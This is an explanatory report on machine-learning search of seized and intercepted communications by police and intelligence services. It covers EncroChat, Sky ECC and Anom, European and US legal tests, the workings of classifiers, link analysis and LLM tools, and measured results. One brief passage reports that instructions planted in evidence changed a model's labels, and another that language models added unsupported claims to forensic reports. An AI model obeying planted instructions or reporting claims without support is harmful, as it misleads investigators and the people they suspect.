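# Machine-learning search of communications by police and intelligence services: surveillance risks and safeguards

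## What is being searched, by whom, and what does the law ask first?

Police forces, intelligence services and financial investigators hold far more private communications than their staff can read. Many now use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to pick out the messages, calls and records that a person should look at. The material can be one suspect's chats or a year of phone records for almost a whole population. The searches mostly target organised crime, money laundering and terrorism. The legal questions are whether the state may collect the communications at all and, separately, whether it may search by machine what it already holds.

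### EncroChat, Sky ECC and Anom

EncroChat sold modified phones for sending encrypted messages. A handset cost around €1,000 and a six-month subscription another €1,500. Entering a special PIN code wiped everything on the device. The French Gendarmerie kept finding the phones in operations against organised crime and began to investigate the company in 2017, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), a press release from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates national prosecutors. The company's servers turned out to be in France. In spring 2020 French police, working with Dutch colleagues, planted software on the phones. France's Court of Cassation later found that the police had captured the messages in readable form, without having to decrypt them. *EncroChat*, a chronology of the litigation in the journal eucrim, contrasts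 this finding with years of public argument about broken encryption.

Published totals for what the police took differ, partly because they count different things. Eurojust gives 115 million, which it calls "criminal conversations" in one paragraph and "messages and data" in another. Computer Weekly's *Three years on, EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6,500 arrests* describes the same 115 million as text messages and photographs. But Mounier (2024), in *AI solutions to tackle operational challenges*, a set of slides from the innovation lab of the EU police agency Europol, lists 100 million text messages, 500 million images and 100 million location points, so the photographs cannot all fit inside the 115 million. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025), an investigation based on internal Europol documents, reports that the agency kept copies of more than 60 million messages. Computer Weekly's *Hungry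 for data*, the British version of the same investigation, gives 60 million "message exchanges" without defining an exchange. If an exchange is a message and its reply, that would be 120 million messages, close to Eurojust's total, but this is a guess. The legal scholars Oerlemans and Royer (2023), in *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation*, cite about 300 million. A little over 100 million texts looks like the safest figure, since Eurojust and Europol both worked on the case and both give totals near that.

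The user counts are easier to reconcile. Computer Weekly's *Germany*, an article on the later German litigation, reports that the network had 66,000 phones and that the implant reached around half of them. That fits Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), who give 32,000 affected users in 122 countries, nearly 4,600 of them in Germany. Eurojust's figure of "over 60 000 users" probably covers everyone on the network.

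Europol had more than fifty analysts working on EncroChat and a second network, Sky ECC. If each took ten seconds per message and worked 1,600 hours a year, fifty analysts would need about four years to read 115 million messages once, without opening any pictures. But British investigators were finding people in danger within days, as gangs short of money during the Covid lockdown called in old debts, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life*. Europol planned to train its own models to flag such messages, but that project ran into difficulties.

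Sky ECC was bigger. In March 2021 Eurojust put it at about 170,000 users worldwide, sending around three million messages a day, with more than a fifth of the users in Belgium and the Netherlands. Oerlemans and Royer reconstruct the operation from Dutch and Belgian judgments. French, Belgian and Dutch investigators developed a way to obtain the encryption keys, a French judge authorised interception from 18 December 2020, and by mid-February police could follow about 70,000 phones. They made the operation public on 9 March, with roughly one billion messages in hand. At the same ten seconds per message, fifty readers would need about 35 years to read them all. Three million messages a day over those twelve weeks makes only about 250 million, so either the billion includes something besides fresh messages from that period or the daily estimate was too low. In January 2023 Eric Snoeck, the head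 of Belgium's federal judicial police, said that his investigators had used "a relatively small proportion" of the evidence (Taipei Times, 2023).

The FBI could read messages sent on Anom phones without breaking in. After law enforcement took down Phantom Secure, an earlier seller of encrypted phones, the bureau recruited someone developing a successor for the criminal market, and this collaborator built in access to every message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021). The phones spread to more than 100 countries, and police obtained some 27 million messages (NPR, 2021). Police arrested more than 800 people.

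### Content, metadata and four ways to hold them

Content is what a communication says: the words of a message, call or email, and any attached files. Metadata, which British law calls "communications data", records who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. In *Bulk Surveillance in the Digital Age*, Murray and Fussey (2019) argue that the common comparison of content to a letter and metadata to its envelope is misleading, because an ordinary day now produces so much metadata. Their example is a state agent who wants to know who attended a protest march. The agent would have to read a lot of content to find out, but one quick metadata search finds every phone that was there at the time, and another finds everyone who contacted the organisers and how often. They conclude that the law should protect content and metadata equally. Metadata is still limited as evidence, since a record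 of forty calls between two phones does not show that the callers were planning anything. The EncroChat data included both, with 100 million location points alongside the texts.

States come to hold this material in four main ways.

Targeted interception means collecting the communications of a named person or device, usually on a warrant. In the 1970s British police suspected James Malone, an antiques dealer, of handling stolen goods and tapped his telephone on a warrant from the Home Secretary. His complaint led to *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that the rules on tapping were too obscure. The court also held that giving police a list of the numbers a subscriber had dialled, without the subscriber's consent, interferes with privacy.

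In bulk interception, the state first collects whole streams of communications and then chooses what to examine, using selectors such as phone numbers, or patterns of behaviour. The practice began with the telegraph and radio. Rojszczak notes in *Bulk Surveillance, Democracy and Human Rights Law in Europe* that until the late 1980s only services with very large budgets could process so much data. Murray and Fussey cite the British services' own account of a 2010 case, in which the services knew that al-Qaida operatives heading for Europe used a distinctive method of communicating. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, worked with partner countries to search bulk data for that method, which led to arrests in several European countries.

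The state can also leave the data with phone and internet companies and require them to keep it. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order operators to keep communications data for up to 12 months. The permitted purposes range from national security to collecting tax. Murray and Fussey point out that the power covers virtually everyone in the country.

Another category is seized datasets, which police obtain by taking devices or servers, or by hacking a messaging service. EncroChat is the standard example. The boundary with bulk interception is blurry. Police and prosecutors presented Sky ECC as an investigation into one company and its customers, but Oerlemans and Royer describe it as bulk interception, which seems reasonable given that police copied the live traffic of tens of thousands of phones for weeks. The label matters because the two categories carry different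 safeguards.

### Who searches, and for what

National police forces mostly look for evidence against particular people and anything urgent. The UK's National Crime Agency, which leads on organised crime, received EncroChat data through Europol and announced 746 arrests when the operation became public. Germany's federal police, the BKA, opened a broader investigation into all EncroChat users in the country.

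Europol's job is to connect cases across borders. It compared the EncroChat messages with its databases and sent close to 700 intelligence packages to national forces, by Eurojust's count.

Intelligence services often start without a suspect. They look for people they have never heard of by mapping who talks to whom around a known extremist or by searching for unusual communication habits. In a British example from 2014, analysts found a previously unknown man overseas in bulk data because he was in contact with an Islamic State supporter in Syria.

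Financial intelligence units are the national offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses and look for money laundering and terrorist financing. They work mainly on payments and account records, so much of their material is not communication in the ordinary sense. But searches of financial records and searches of communications are becoming more closely linked. In 2022 Belgium's justice minister said that the country's investigators had used machine learning to filter Sky ECC messages for criminal word combinations, and would next develop an algorithm to trace suspicious money flows, for example in cryptocurrency.

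### The legal test, step by step

In Europe the basic right is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it, including to the United Kingdom. Within the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies. Article 7 of the Charter closely follows Article 8 of the Convention, and Article 8 of the Charter adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. Bodies that process such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes and on a legal basis, and an independent authority must check that they comply. This separate right is relevant to machine search because running software over stored messages is processing even if no officer opens one.

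European judges follow the same steps in each case. They first ask whether there is an *interference*, meaning a state act that limits the right and so needs justification. This is a low bar. Murray and Fussey note that retaining communications data in bulk counts as an interference before anyone looks at it.

The next test is whether the measure has a basis in domestic law that is clear enough to protect people against arbitrary use. For EncroChat, the French authorities relied on provisions of the criminal procedure code, introduced in 2011, that allow police to capture data from devices in secret. A judge must authorise the capture in writing and state the offence, the targeted system and the duration. French critics object that the state kept the technical method secret on national defence grounds, so defendants could not check how police had obtained the messages or whether they were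 complete.

The third step, a *legitimate aim*, rarely causes trouble. Fighting serious crime and protecting national security both qualify.

Most of the argument is about *necessity and proportionality*. The state has to show that the intrusion meets a pressing social need, that no milder measure would do, and that the benefit justifies it. Investigators point out that the EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023, including 197 of what Eurojust calls high-value targets, and to the seizure of more than 100 tonnes of cocaine. Australian police say that Anom helped them disrupt 20 threats to kill. These results are substantial, but they do not show how many of the same cases police could have made by narrower means. According to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*, a German judge refused to admit EncroChat evidence partly because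 prosecutors had not established that intercepting every EncroChat user in Germany was the only way to get evidence of serious crimes. Other German judges have been more accepting, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 2022 that such data was admissible.

Much also depends on who used the network. Belgian authorities argued that Sky ECC's customers were almost exclusively criminals, which would make a broad measure easier to defend, but hard evidence is scarce. In the earlier case of Ennetcom, another encrypted phone company, Dutch prosecutors analysed 458 conversations and found criminal topics in 359 of them, or 78.4%. They had identified the topics by keywords such as drug slang, and the court did not accept that all 359 were necessarily criminal. Even on the prosecutors' own count, about one conversation in five showed no sign of crime. Berthélémy (2021), in *How Europol's reform enables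 'NSA-style' surveillance operations*, written for the digital rights network EDRi, stresses that the people behind such conversations may include lawyers, doctors, journalists and whistleblowers with good reasons to want a secure phone. Still, the state can much more easily justify a broad measure against a network where most conversations concern crime than one covering twelve months of phone records for a whole country.

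Secrecy also makes the benefit hard to measure. Murray and Fussey quote the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who found that analysts usually identify a threat by combining several sources, so a success can seldom be credited to a single power.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires warrants to be based on probable cause and to specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A court first decides whether the state carried out a "search" at all, which since *Katz v. United States* (1967) has largely depended on whether the person could reasonably expect privacy. If not, the amendment usually gives no protection, and the court does not weigh the benefit of the surveillance against the intrusion. On the same facts, a European court would normally find an interference with privacy and then consider whether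 it was proportionate.

### Collecting and searching

These tests developed around the moment when the state obtains a communication, for example by tapping a line or opening a letter. When the state holds a billion stored messages, much of what matters happens after that moment. Oerlemans and Royer divide a data-driven investigation into four steps, which Dutch police specialists call collect, store, analyse and engage (making arrests, issuing warnings or taking other action). They find that practitioners concentrate on collection, which criminal procedure regulates in some detail, while courts have paid little attention to analysis.

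A French judge authorised the hack of EncroChat. German prosecutors then asked France for the data, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that they could do so without a judge's approval, because France already had the messages and was only passing them on. Neither decision settled what software German police could then run on the messages.

In its *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022), the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, classed the use of machine-learning models to find and prioritise decrypted messages as a "substantial change" in how Europol handled personal data. The EDPS was concerned that a model might misidentify people or attribute to them things they had not done, and it held that Europol had to assess those risks before going ahead. Europol had told the EDPS that machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks. This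 is roughly the argument that police have always been free to read evidence they lawfully hold, and that a program that sorts messages is just a faster way of reading, so nothing more needs settling.

The regulator has the stronger argument, at least where nobody suspected the people in the data beforehand. Unlike an officer reading a known suspect's messages, a program that searches everyone's messages produces suspects, and police can run it again years later with better software and for another country's purposes. According to heise online's *Decrypted chats*, French authorities passed decrypted Sky ECC data to Turkey, and Australian police supplied information from Anom, for an operation that Europol called "data-driven". Europol helped by checking the suspects against airline passenger records, by which time the messages were four years old.

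## How does software find the relevant messages among millions?

Suppose police have hacked a network of encrypted phones and copied ten million messages. In one, a man named Vos writes in Dutch to a man named Bas: "Oom gaat vrijdag slapen. 20 voor de chauffeur, helft nu. Rico heeft de garage in Breda." In English this is "Uncle goes to sleep Friday. 20 for the driver, half now. Rico has the garage in Breda." Vos is ordering a murder. A minute later he sends Bas a voice message. The network and the people are fictional, but police forces already use most of the steps that would bring this message to a detective.

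### From a phone to readable text

A messaging app stores chats in a database, usually with the words in one table, the contacts in another and the time as a long number. Extraction software uses a small program for each app, called a parser, to assemble these pieces into a dated message from one person to another. EncroChat phones kept their history in a Realm database, and the UK's National Crime Agency wrote its own software to process that history alongside the live messages, according to Computer Weekly. If an app changes its format, the parser can miss records without anyone noticing.

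Even one phone produces a lot of material. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, ran 388 parsers on a public test copy of an Android phone. All 388 finished, and they produced 361,058 records. But the researchers found a duplicate export, two exports that mixed up different tables, and error traces in 13 groups of records. They set the doubtful groups aside and worked with 2,192 checked records.

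Police who hack a network also need the messages in readable form. On EncroChat they captured readable messages, and for Sky ECC they obtained the decryption keys. Where a key is missing, the conversation has a gap, and a reader can misunderstand a reply such as "yes, do it" without the question before it.

Dutch investigators do much of this work on Hansken, a platform supplied by the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the state's forensic laboratory. The platform dates from 2015, according to the *Hansken* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of the software its agencies use. Hansken breaks seized files into content and metadata, converts them into standard fields and stores these in an index. The index lists where each word occurs, like the one at the back of a book, so a search does not have to go through billions of items from the beginning. Each result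 links back to the original evidence, which Hansken leaves unchanged.

Hansken's developers argue that case investigators should do their own searches, because digital experts often do not know the case well enough to know what to look for. This is sensible, but it also lets more people search the material.

Speech-recognition software must first turn Vos's voice message into text. A foreign force would then run both messages through machine translation. "Goes to sleep" is a correct translation of "gaat slapen", but a British analyst who does not know the slang would see nothing suspicious in it. Language can also affect which messages people examine first. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a pilot in which a classification system repeatedly gave non-English chats low priority, which delayed the examination of relevant Arabic messages. The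 review does not identify the pilot, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

Next, software tags the names, places, dates and sums in each message, a step called entity extraction. The model uses context to label each word, for example "Rico" as a person and "Breda" as a place. Fischer, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* that some of these tools learned from public text such as Wikipedia, which raises doubts about how well they handle less common languages. Vos's message is hard to tag even in good Dutch. "Uncle" could be a relative or a nickname, and "20" could be thousands of euros or kilos of cocaine. If the software records 20 kilos, the message will appear in searches for drug shipments, even though it is about a murder plot.

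### Searching by word and by meaning

A detective can now run a query, a search of communications the state already holds. The oldest kind uses keywords. A search for "moord" (murder) or "pistool" (pistol) will miss Vos's message because it contains neither word, while "slapen" (to sleep) will find it along with ordinary messages about going to bed. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) describes the same problem on phones seized in drug cases, where dealers use coded language that differs from the investigators' keywords and the phones also hold a lot of personal conversation.

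One remedy is for the software to suggest more search words. The Algorithm Register's *Querykeyer* entry describes a tool that the Dutch police are developing to do this. A small neural network compares the words that occur near each other in a year of police texts, so that a user who types "firearm" also gets "handgun" and "vuwa", a police abbreviation. It ignores words that occur fewer than 15 times. This should work well on police reports but would probably do much less for Vos's message, because officers and drug gangs write differently. *LLM-based keyword augmentation for title-driven evidence selection* describes a Korean method that instead uses a large language model to expand the investigator's keywords, and gives it only non-sensitive facts about the case.

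Search by meaning removes the need to guess the word. A language model turns every message into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers or more, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The query becomes a vector too, and the software measures how close the two are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with (0.9, 0.2) for the query "plan to kill someone", (0.8, 0.4) for Vos's message and (0.2, 0.9) for a mother's message that the baby is asleep. The cosine with the query is 0.97 for Vos's message and 0.42 for the mother's, so the software ranks Vos's message higher.

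That result depends on a model trained on text that uses "sleep" for killing. A model trained on ordinary Dutch would probably put Vos's message next to the mother's. The Dutch police use search by meaning on old unsolved cases, with an open-source Dutch model built without police data, according to the Algorithm Register's *Search application cold cases*. The model seems a good fit because officers wrote most of those files in normal sentences. The detective has to pick one case file before searching, and each result comes with its source and page number.

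### Scoring a message for danger

A classifier is a model that scores each item for belonging to a category. The NFI built one to detect threats to life for the Dutch police just before the EncroChat messages arrived. The NFI started from a model it had developed in late 2019 to recognise talk about drugs. That model had first learned general language from web pages and newspaper articles, and then the language of suspected criminals from their messages. To adapt it to threats, the NFI listed "signal words" such as "dead", "sleep", "dolls" and "disappear". Police officers labelled sentences containing these words as threatening or non-threatening, and the NFI trained the model on tens of thousands of the labelled sentences.

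Engineers call this last stage fine-tuning. The model gives a labelled sentence a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the software computes a penalty, usually −ln(*s*) if the officer labelled it threatening and −ln(1 − *s*) if not. If Vos's message were a training example labelled threatening, a score of 0.3 would give a penalty of 1.20, and a score of 0.9 would give 0.11. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this many times over all the examples.

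A weakness of this training method is that the examples contained the signal words, so the model was trained on few threats without them. Vos wrote "sleep", so his message would probably score high. A message such as "the plumber is visiting Uncle on Friday" might not. The Algorithm Register's *Threat To Life model* entry acknowledges that the model can have blind spots and miss threats.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a message. Imagine a test set of 1,000 labelled messages that the model has not seen, 40 of them real threats. With a threshold of 0.9, the model flags 25 messages, of which 22 are threats. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are relevant, is 88%, but its *recall*, the share of relevant messages that it flags, is only 55%. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 120 messages, including 38 threats, so recall rises to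 95% and precision falls to 32%. The lower threshold makes sense for murder plots, because missing a threat is far worse than reading 95 more messages. Threats make up much less than 4% of live traffic, so a larger share of the flagged messages there would be false alarms.

Police can also sort the messages by score, without setting a threshold, and read down the list until the shift ends. What gets read then depends on staffing, so a message that scores 0.6 may be read on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Friday.

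By July 2020 Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that they were in danger. Britain's National Crime Agency, which used keyword searches and its own software instead of the Dutch model, reported that it had prevented 200 threats to life by the same month. These numbers count different things, and the countries had different numbers of users, so they do not show whether the model found threats that keywords would have missed. The Dutch police still use the model. Its impact assessment field in the register is empty, whereas Hansken is classed there as a high-risk AI system and has a data protection impact assessment listed.

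The Dutch police also use classifiers to sort their own records for signs of organised crime. According to the Algorithm Register's *Text classification for undermining themes*, the models learn from officers' judgements of relevance, show why they rated a text as they did and exclude a list of words for ethical reasons. The police retrain the models regularly, which could reinforce how they already rank records. If officers mainly read the records that a model ranks highly, most of the new training examples will come from those records.

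Clustering groups messages whose vectors lie close together, without needing labels. An analyst then has to find out what each group is about. Europol's *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), an internal policy, lists clustering among the techniques for finding the right part of a large dataset.

### Who stands between whom

Link analysis maps people, accounts and devices as a network to find groups and central figures. It needs only metadata, so it works even when nobody can read the messages. *Analyzing CDR/IPDR data to find People Network from Encrypted Messaging Services* (2018) reconstructed contacts between users of encrypted apps from their phone and internet records, using anonymised data from a special unit of the Delhi police.

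Suppose the records show that Vos, Noor and Bas all talk to one another, Bas also talks to Rico, and Rico talks to Lena. *Degree centrality* is the number of people someone is in direct contact with. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs whose shortest path runs through that person.

| Person | In contact with | Degree | Betweenness |
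|---|---|---|---|
| Vos | Noor, Bas | 2 | 0 |
| Noor | Vos, Bas | 2 | 0 |
| Bas | Vos, Noor, Rico | 3 | 4 |
| Rico | Bas, Lena | 2 | 3 |
| Lena | Rico | 1 | 0 |

Bas scores 4 because Vos and Noor can each reach Rico and Lena only through him. Rico has the same number of contacts as Vos but a betweenness of 3, since everyone else needs him to reach Lena. *Detecting criminal organizations in mobile phone networks* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2014) says that someone with high betweenness may be a gatekeeper, whose removal could break up a criminal network. The paper also uses measures such as eigenvector centrality, which scores people higher for having well-connected contacts.

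In the example, though, the man who ordered the murder scores zero. Careful organisers often talk to few people, and Rico might be a mechanic with a lot of customers. Centrality measures a person's position in the traffic and is poor evidence of guilt by itself.

Software can also split a network into groups. A standard method looks for the division with the highest *modularity*. For each group, the software takes the share of all links that fall inside it and subtracts the share expected by chance, which is the group's total degree divided by twice the number of links, then squared. Modularity is the sum of the results. In the example, which has five links, putting Vos, Noor and Bas in one group and Rico and Lena in another gives (3/5 − (7/10)²) + (1/5 − (3/10)²) = 0.22. Moving Bas to Rico's group gives 0.08, so the software keeps the first division.

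The method can miss small groups in a large network, and it puts each person in exactly one group, even a driver who works for two gangs. Ferrara and colleagues therefore let detectives correct the groups by hand in their program, LogAnalysis, which they used on a real criminal investigation. The corrections add knowledge that the phone records lack, but also the detective's existing beliefs. Each dot in LogAnalysis represents a phone, so a person with two phones appears twice until someone connects them.

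Larger platforms combine messages with the state's other databases. Well-known products in this market include Palantir's Gotham, DataWalk and i2 Analyst's Notebook. A platform like Gotham generally starts by sorting the records in each database into common categories such as person, phone, vehicle and event. It then matches records that seem to describe the same thing, so "R. Jansen" in a vehicle register, "Rico" in a chat and a witness in a burglary report can become one profile. It can also wrongly merge two men who have similar names and share an address. Once the records are linked, a single search for Rico's number can return his car, his contacts and his old witness statement. Germany's Constitutional Court has set limits on this kind of police analysis.

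Fischer and colleagues report that most of these systems use established calculations, such as centrality, and fixed keyword filters. Machine learning is a newer addition, used to score relevance, attribute material to people and match faces. They consider its reliability and hidden biases unclear, and question whether the same analysis would give the same result after a software update.

### Putting a name to a voice

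The methods described so far link phones, so to test whether Vos himself was speaking, police can compare the voice message with a recording known to be his. Speaker-identification software typically turns each recording into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. Forensic experts usually express the result as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that similarity if the speakers are the same divided by its probability if they are different. If 40% of same-speaker pairs match that closely and 0.4% of different-speaker pairs do, the ratio is 100. This does not make it 99% certain that Vos is the speaker, because that probability also depends on how many other people could have used the phone.

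Eleni Sergidou develops such methods for the NFI's cases. She told Folia, a magazine at the University of Amsterdam, that the recordings are often of poor quality, for example when they come from tapped phone lines, and that criminals may distort their voices. Her model therefore also uses the speaker's choice of words, including fillers such as "eh" and "so", and needs adjusting to each case.

ROXANNE, a research project that the EU funded from 2019 to 2022, aimed to combine speech, text and network analysis in one platform for police working on organised crime. If voice comparison leaves two candidates for a caller, the software may use call records to favour the one who already talks to the person being called. But this means that someone's contacts can count as evidence that a voice is theirs.

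### Asking questions in plain language

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let a detective ask "who is arranging the driver?" instead of composing a search. No model can process ten million messages at once, so the system usually retrieves the most relevant ones by vector search and passes them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

*DF-graph* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of this idea using the model GPT-4o. The test material included five anonymised sets of messages from real criminal cases, the largest with 16,653 messages, and a chat version of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. The 35 questions covered matters such as motive and concealment. GPT-4o on its own, given 35 messages, answered 21% correctly. It answered 41% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 57% with the team's system, which links the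 messages in a graph by order, reply and speaker before retrieving them.

The paper describes this score as the share of correct yes-or-no answers, which is odd because a coin toss would get about half of them right. The researchers may have counted unclear answers as wrong. Either way, 57% is far too low to rely on. The graph also includes links such as "causes" and "contradicts" that GPT-4o inferred, so a neat chain of evidence may rest partly on the model's guesses. Newer models would probably do better.

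The researchers then asked eight forensic professionals from government-affiliated units to write conclusions using the answers. They were right 78% of the time with the graph system and 41% of the time with GPT-4o alone, and they worked faster with the graph system. These results are encouraging for a small study, but more than a fifth of the conclusions reached with the graph system were still wrong.

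Other tests have had better results. Korean police provided more than 140,000 messages from drug cases for a study of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, and the models effectively told real criminal talk from metaphor, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, July 09 2025* (2025). In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), a phone case study, 40 of the 42 items the model extracted were correct and it missed none.

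These models seem to find items more easily than they write about them. In a 2026 experiment, Das and colleagues gave Gemini, Llama and Qwen the same checked evidence from two phones and asked each for a report on each phone. They divided the six reports into 612 claims and checked each against the evidence. For the public test phone, all three models found all 27 facts that belonged in the report. Yet across both phones, 163 claims, or 27%, had no support in the evidence, and four contradicted it. The evidence from the second phone was deliberately limited to technical records with nothing to report, but the models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. On the public phone, 168 of Gemini's 189 required references were valid, compared with none of Llama's 135.

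An unsupported claim may be true, but a detective has to check the messages to find out. The wording of the request also matters. In an example from *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, a model included or left out important signs of an intruder depending on whether it was asked to summarise "suspicious behavior" or "all activity". Text in the evidence can affect the output too. When Kim, Kim and Min planted instructions in it, a model changed its labels.

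Agents go further because they are language models that choose and carry out their own next steps. After finding Vos's message, an agent might search for Rico's number, open Lena's chats and draft a report. *Structural Inference in Undocumented Mobile Databases* (2026) proposes a benchmark for agents on a narrower task, working out how an unfamiliar app stores its data. Agents create a privacy problem because they can follow each new lead into another person's messages without an officer deciding that they should.

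Police are buying and building such systems while this research continues. On 31 August 2026, South Korea's national police began giving frontline investigators an AI system for finding suspects in large datasets, according to MLex's *South Korean police deploy AI system to analyze investigative data* (2026). The system took four years to develop and covers voice phishing, drug offences and financial crime.

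### The detective and the case file

Vos's message appears near the top of a detective's list with a score of, say, 0.94. Under the Dutch rule, a person decides whether to act. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the detective reads the whole conversation and finds out who "Uncle" is or simply trusts the score. PANELFIT's *Business understanding*, guidance from an EU-funded project on data protection in research, suggests that reviewers should have to justify both following and rejecting a tool's suggestion, for example by filling in a field before the case can proceed. This would take time but leave a record.

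If she acts on a finding, she writes it into an official report by hand, as Hansken's users do. For someone else to check it, the file would need to include the original Dutch, any translation, the query and the version of the model that produced the score. Hansken shows its users when AI is involved, and the police log which version of their record-sorting models made each prediction.

The table follows the message back through these steps, with the people whom each one exposes.

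| Step | What could go wrong | Whose privacy is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The parser drops the message or gets its time wrong | Everyone on the network and everyone who wrote to them |
| Transcription and translation | The slang becomes an innocent remark | Anyone speaking in the background |
| Tagging | "20" becomes a drug weight | People whom others merely mention |
| Search and scoring | Vos scores low, a tired parent scores high | People whose messages resemble a threat |
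| Link analysis | A mechanic looks like a middleman | Contacts of contacts |
| Joining databases | Two Ricos become one | Victims and witnesses in old files |
| Summary by a language model | The report adds a motive that nobody expressed | Anyone the model draws conclusions about |
| Human review | The detective trusts the score | Everyone in the conversations she opens |

If five steps in the process each preserve a threat correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 77% of threats reach the detective intact. Mistakes before the scoring tend to hide people like Vos. Later mistakes, in the network map, the merged profile and the summary, look like findings and are more likely to put suspicion on people like Rico.

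## What do the searches find, and whom do they flag by mistake?

The clearest results come from the hacked phone networks. According to Eurojust, by June 2023 courts had sentenced people caught through EncroChat to a total of 7,134 years in prison. Investigators had seized or frozen almost €900 million and seized 923 weapons and 163 tonnes of cannabis. In Britain, police had seized more than £54 million in cash and 77 firearms when the National Crime Agency announced its results.

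The best figures for Sky ECC come from Belgium. After almost five years, courts had convicted more than 1,200 people, according to Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*, and investigators had identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects. About a quarter of the potential suspects have been convicted so far. Some of the others live abroad or are waiting for trial, and some may have done nothing wrong, but the totals don't separate these groups. The messages also helped to solve fifteen murders in Albania.

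The case counts are also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *Belgium's biggest bust* (2024) gives 586 case files after three years, whereas Belga gives 470 cases after five, so the police have probably changed what they count. In one Brussels trial that used messages from both networks, the court convicted 119 defendants and acquitted nine, according to OCCRP's *Belgian Court Convicts 119 in Sky ECC Case*. This 7% acquittal rate doesn't measure how often the searches picked out the wrong person, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring.

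Arrests may also do little to shrink the drug trade. Three years after the Sky ECC raids, The Brussels Times reported that turf wars in Brussels had caused a surge in drug violence. The murders that police prevented are better evidence of benefit, since a warning can save someone's life even if the drug trade doesn't shrink.

### What the software added

Almost all of these results depended on getting the data, and far fewer depended on machine learning. Computer Weekly reports that only the Dutch police used the Dutch threat model during the EncroChat operation. Analysts at Europol's joint centre, like the British, searched by keyword. Swedish police used EncroChat messages to avert ten planned murders, and there is no sign that they had similar software. Solomon found from internal documents that Europol was still planning its own models in late 2020, so they had no part in the early arrests.

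In the summary of their EuroPython talk, *Threat to Life* (2023), the Dutch model's developers say it helped to warn dozens of potential victims. This is plausible but untested. A fair test would run the model and a good keyword list over the same messages and count the real threats an officer finds in the first thousand messages each method returns.

Investigators had obtained Sky ECC's encryption keys and used machine learning to filter messages they could already read. The Brussels Times credits artificial intelligence with cracking Sky ECC, which appears to be a mistake.

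Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. The Forensic Capability Network (2024), which supports forensic work in British police forces, tested language models on messages from cases of violence against women and girls. In one test, a model picked out three aggressive phrases from 456 messages in just over a minute, about 21 times faster than an average investigator, who would need roughly three seconds per message. The time saved would be large on a seized phone with 100,000 messages, but three phrases are far too few to estimate how many a model would miss.

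### The British and American reviews

Intelligence services rarely publish their results, so the best evidence about those results comes from outsiders with security clearance. In 2016 the British government asked David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, whether the services needed their bulk powers. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) placed the burden of proof on the services. His team examined about 60 case studies, questioned some 85 officials and read intelligence reports from the time. They also asked for internal documents, including any that were unhelpful to the services, and received a large quantity without redactions.

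In 2015 GCHQ searched bulk metadata for new phones that known plotters might be using. Each phone looked harmless by itself, but together they formed a network, and police stopped the plot in its final hours. After attacks in France, GCHQ sorted through about 1,600 leads within days. When kidnappers took hostages in Afghanistan, analysts located them within 72 hours and then learned from intercepted content that the hostages were in immediate danger of being killed. British forces rescued them.

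Anderson concluded that the services had proved the need for three of the four powers, including bulk interception. He found a distinct case for the fourth, hacking devices in bulk, but considered it not yet proven because the services had not used that power. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on bulk interception.

But the services chose the case studies, and Anderson's team could question those involved and check the documents for only nine of the thirteen interception cases. Of the other four, the team had no other knowledge of two, which concerned cocaine smuggling and human trafficking, so the review is weaker on organised crime than on terrorism. Anderson also found that the services made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. Managers told him that when a search did not produce an answer, analysts ran more searches until one did. He suspected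 that the usefulness of bulk interception had seemed too obvious to need measuring. The government had not asked him whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group that had campaigned on the bill, notes that Anderson delivered his report two months after the government published his terms of reference. Liberty had also told him that targeted interception could have replaced bulk interception in some of the published cases. One case involved an unknown email account in contact with an extremist in Syria. Liberty argued that analysts could have found the account by following the contacts of people they were already watching. Anderson replied that this would have missed the account because the extremists were switching between several means of communication. His argument is probably stronger, but he had seen secret evidence that Liberty had not.

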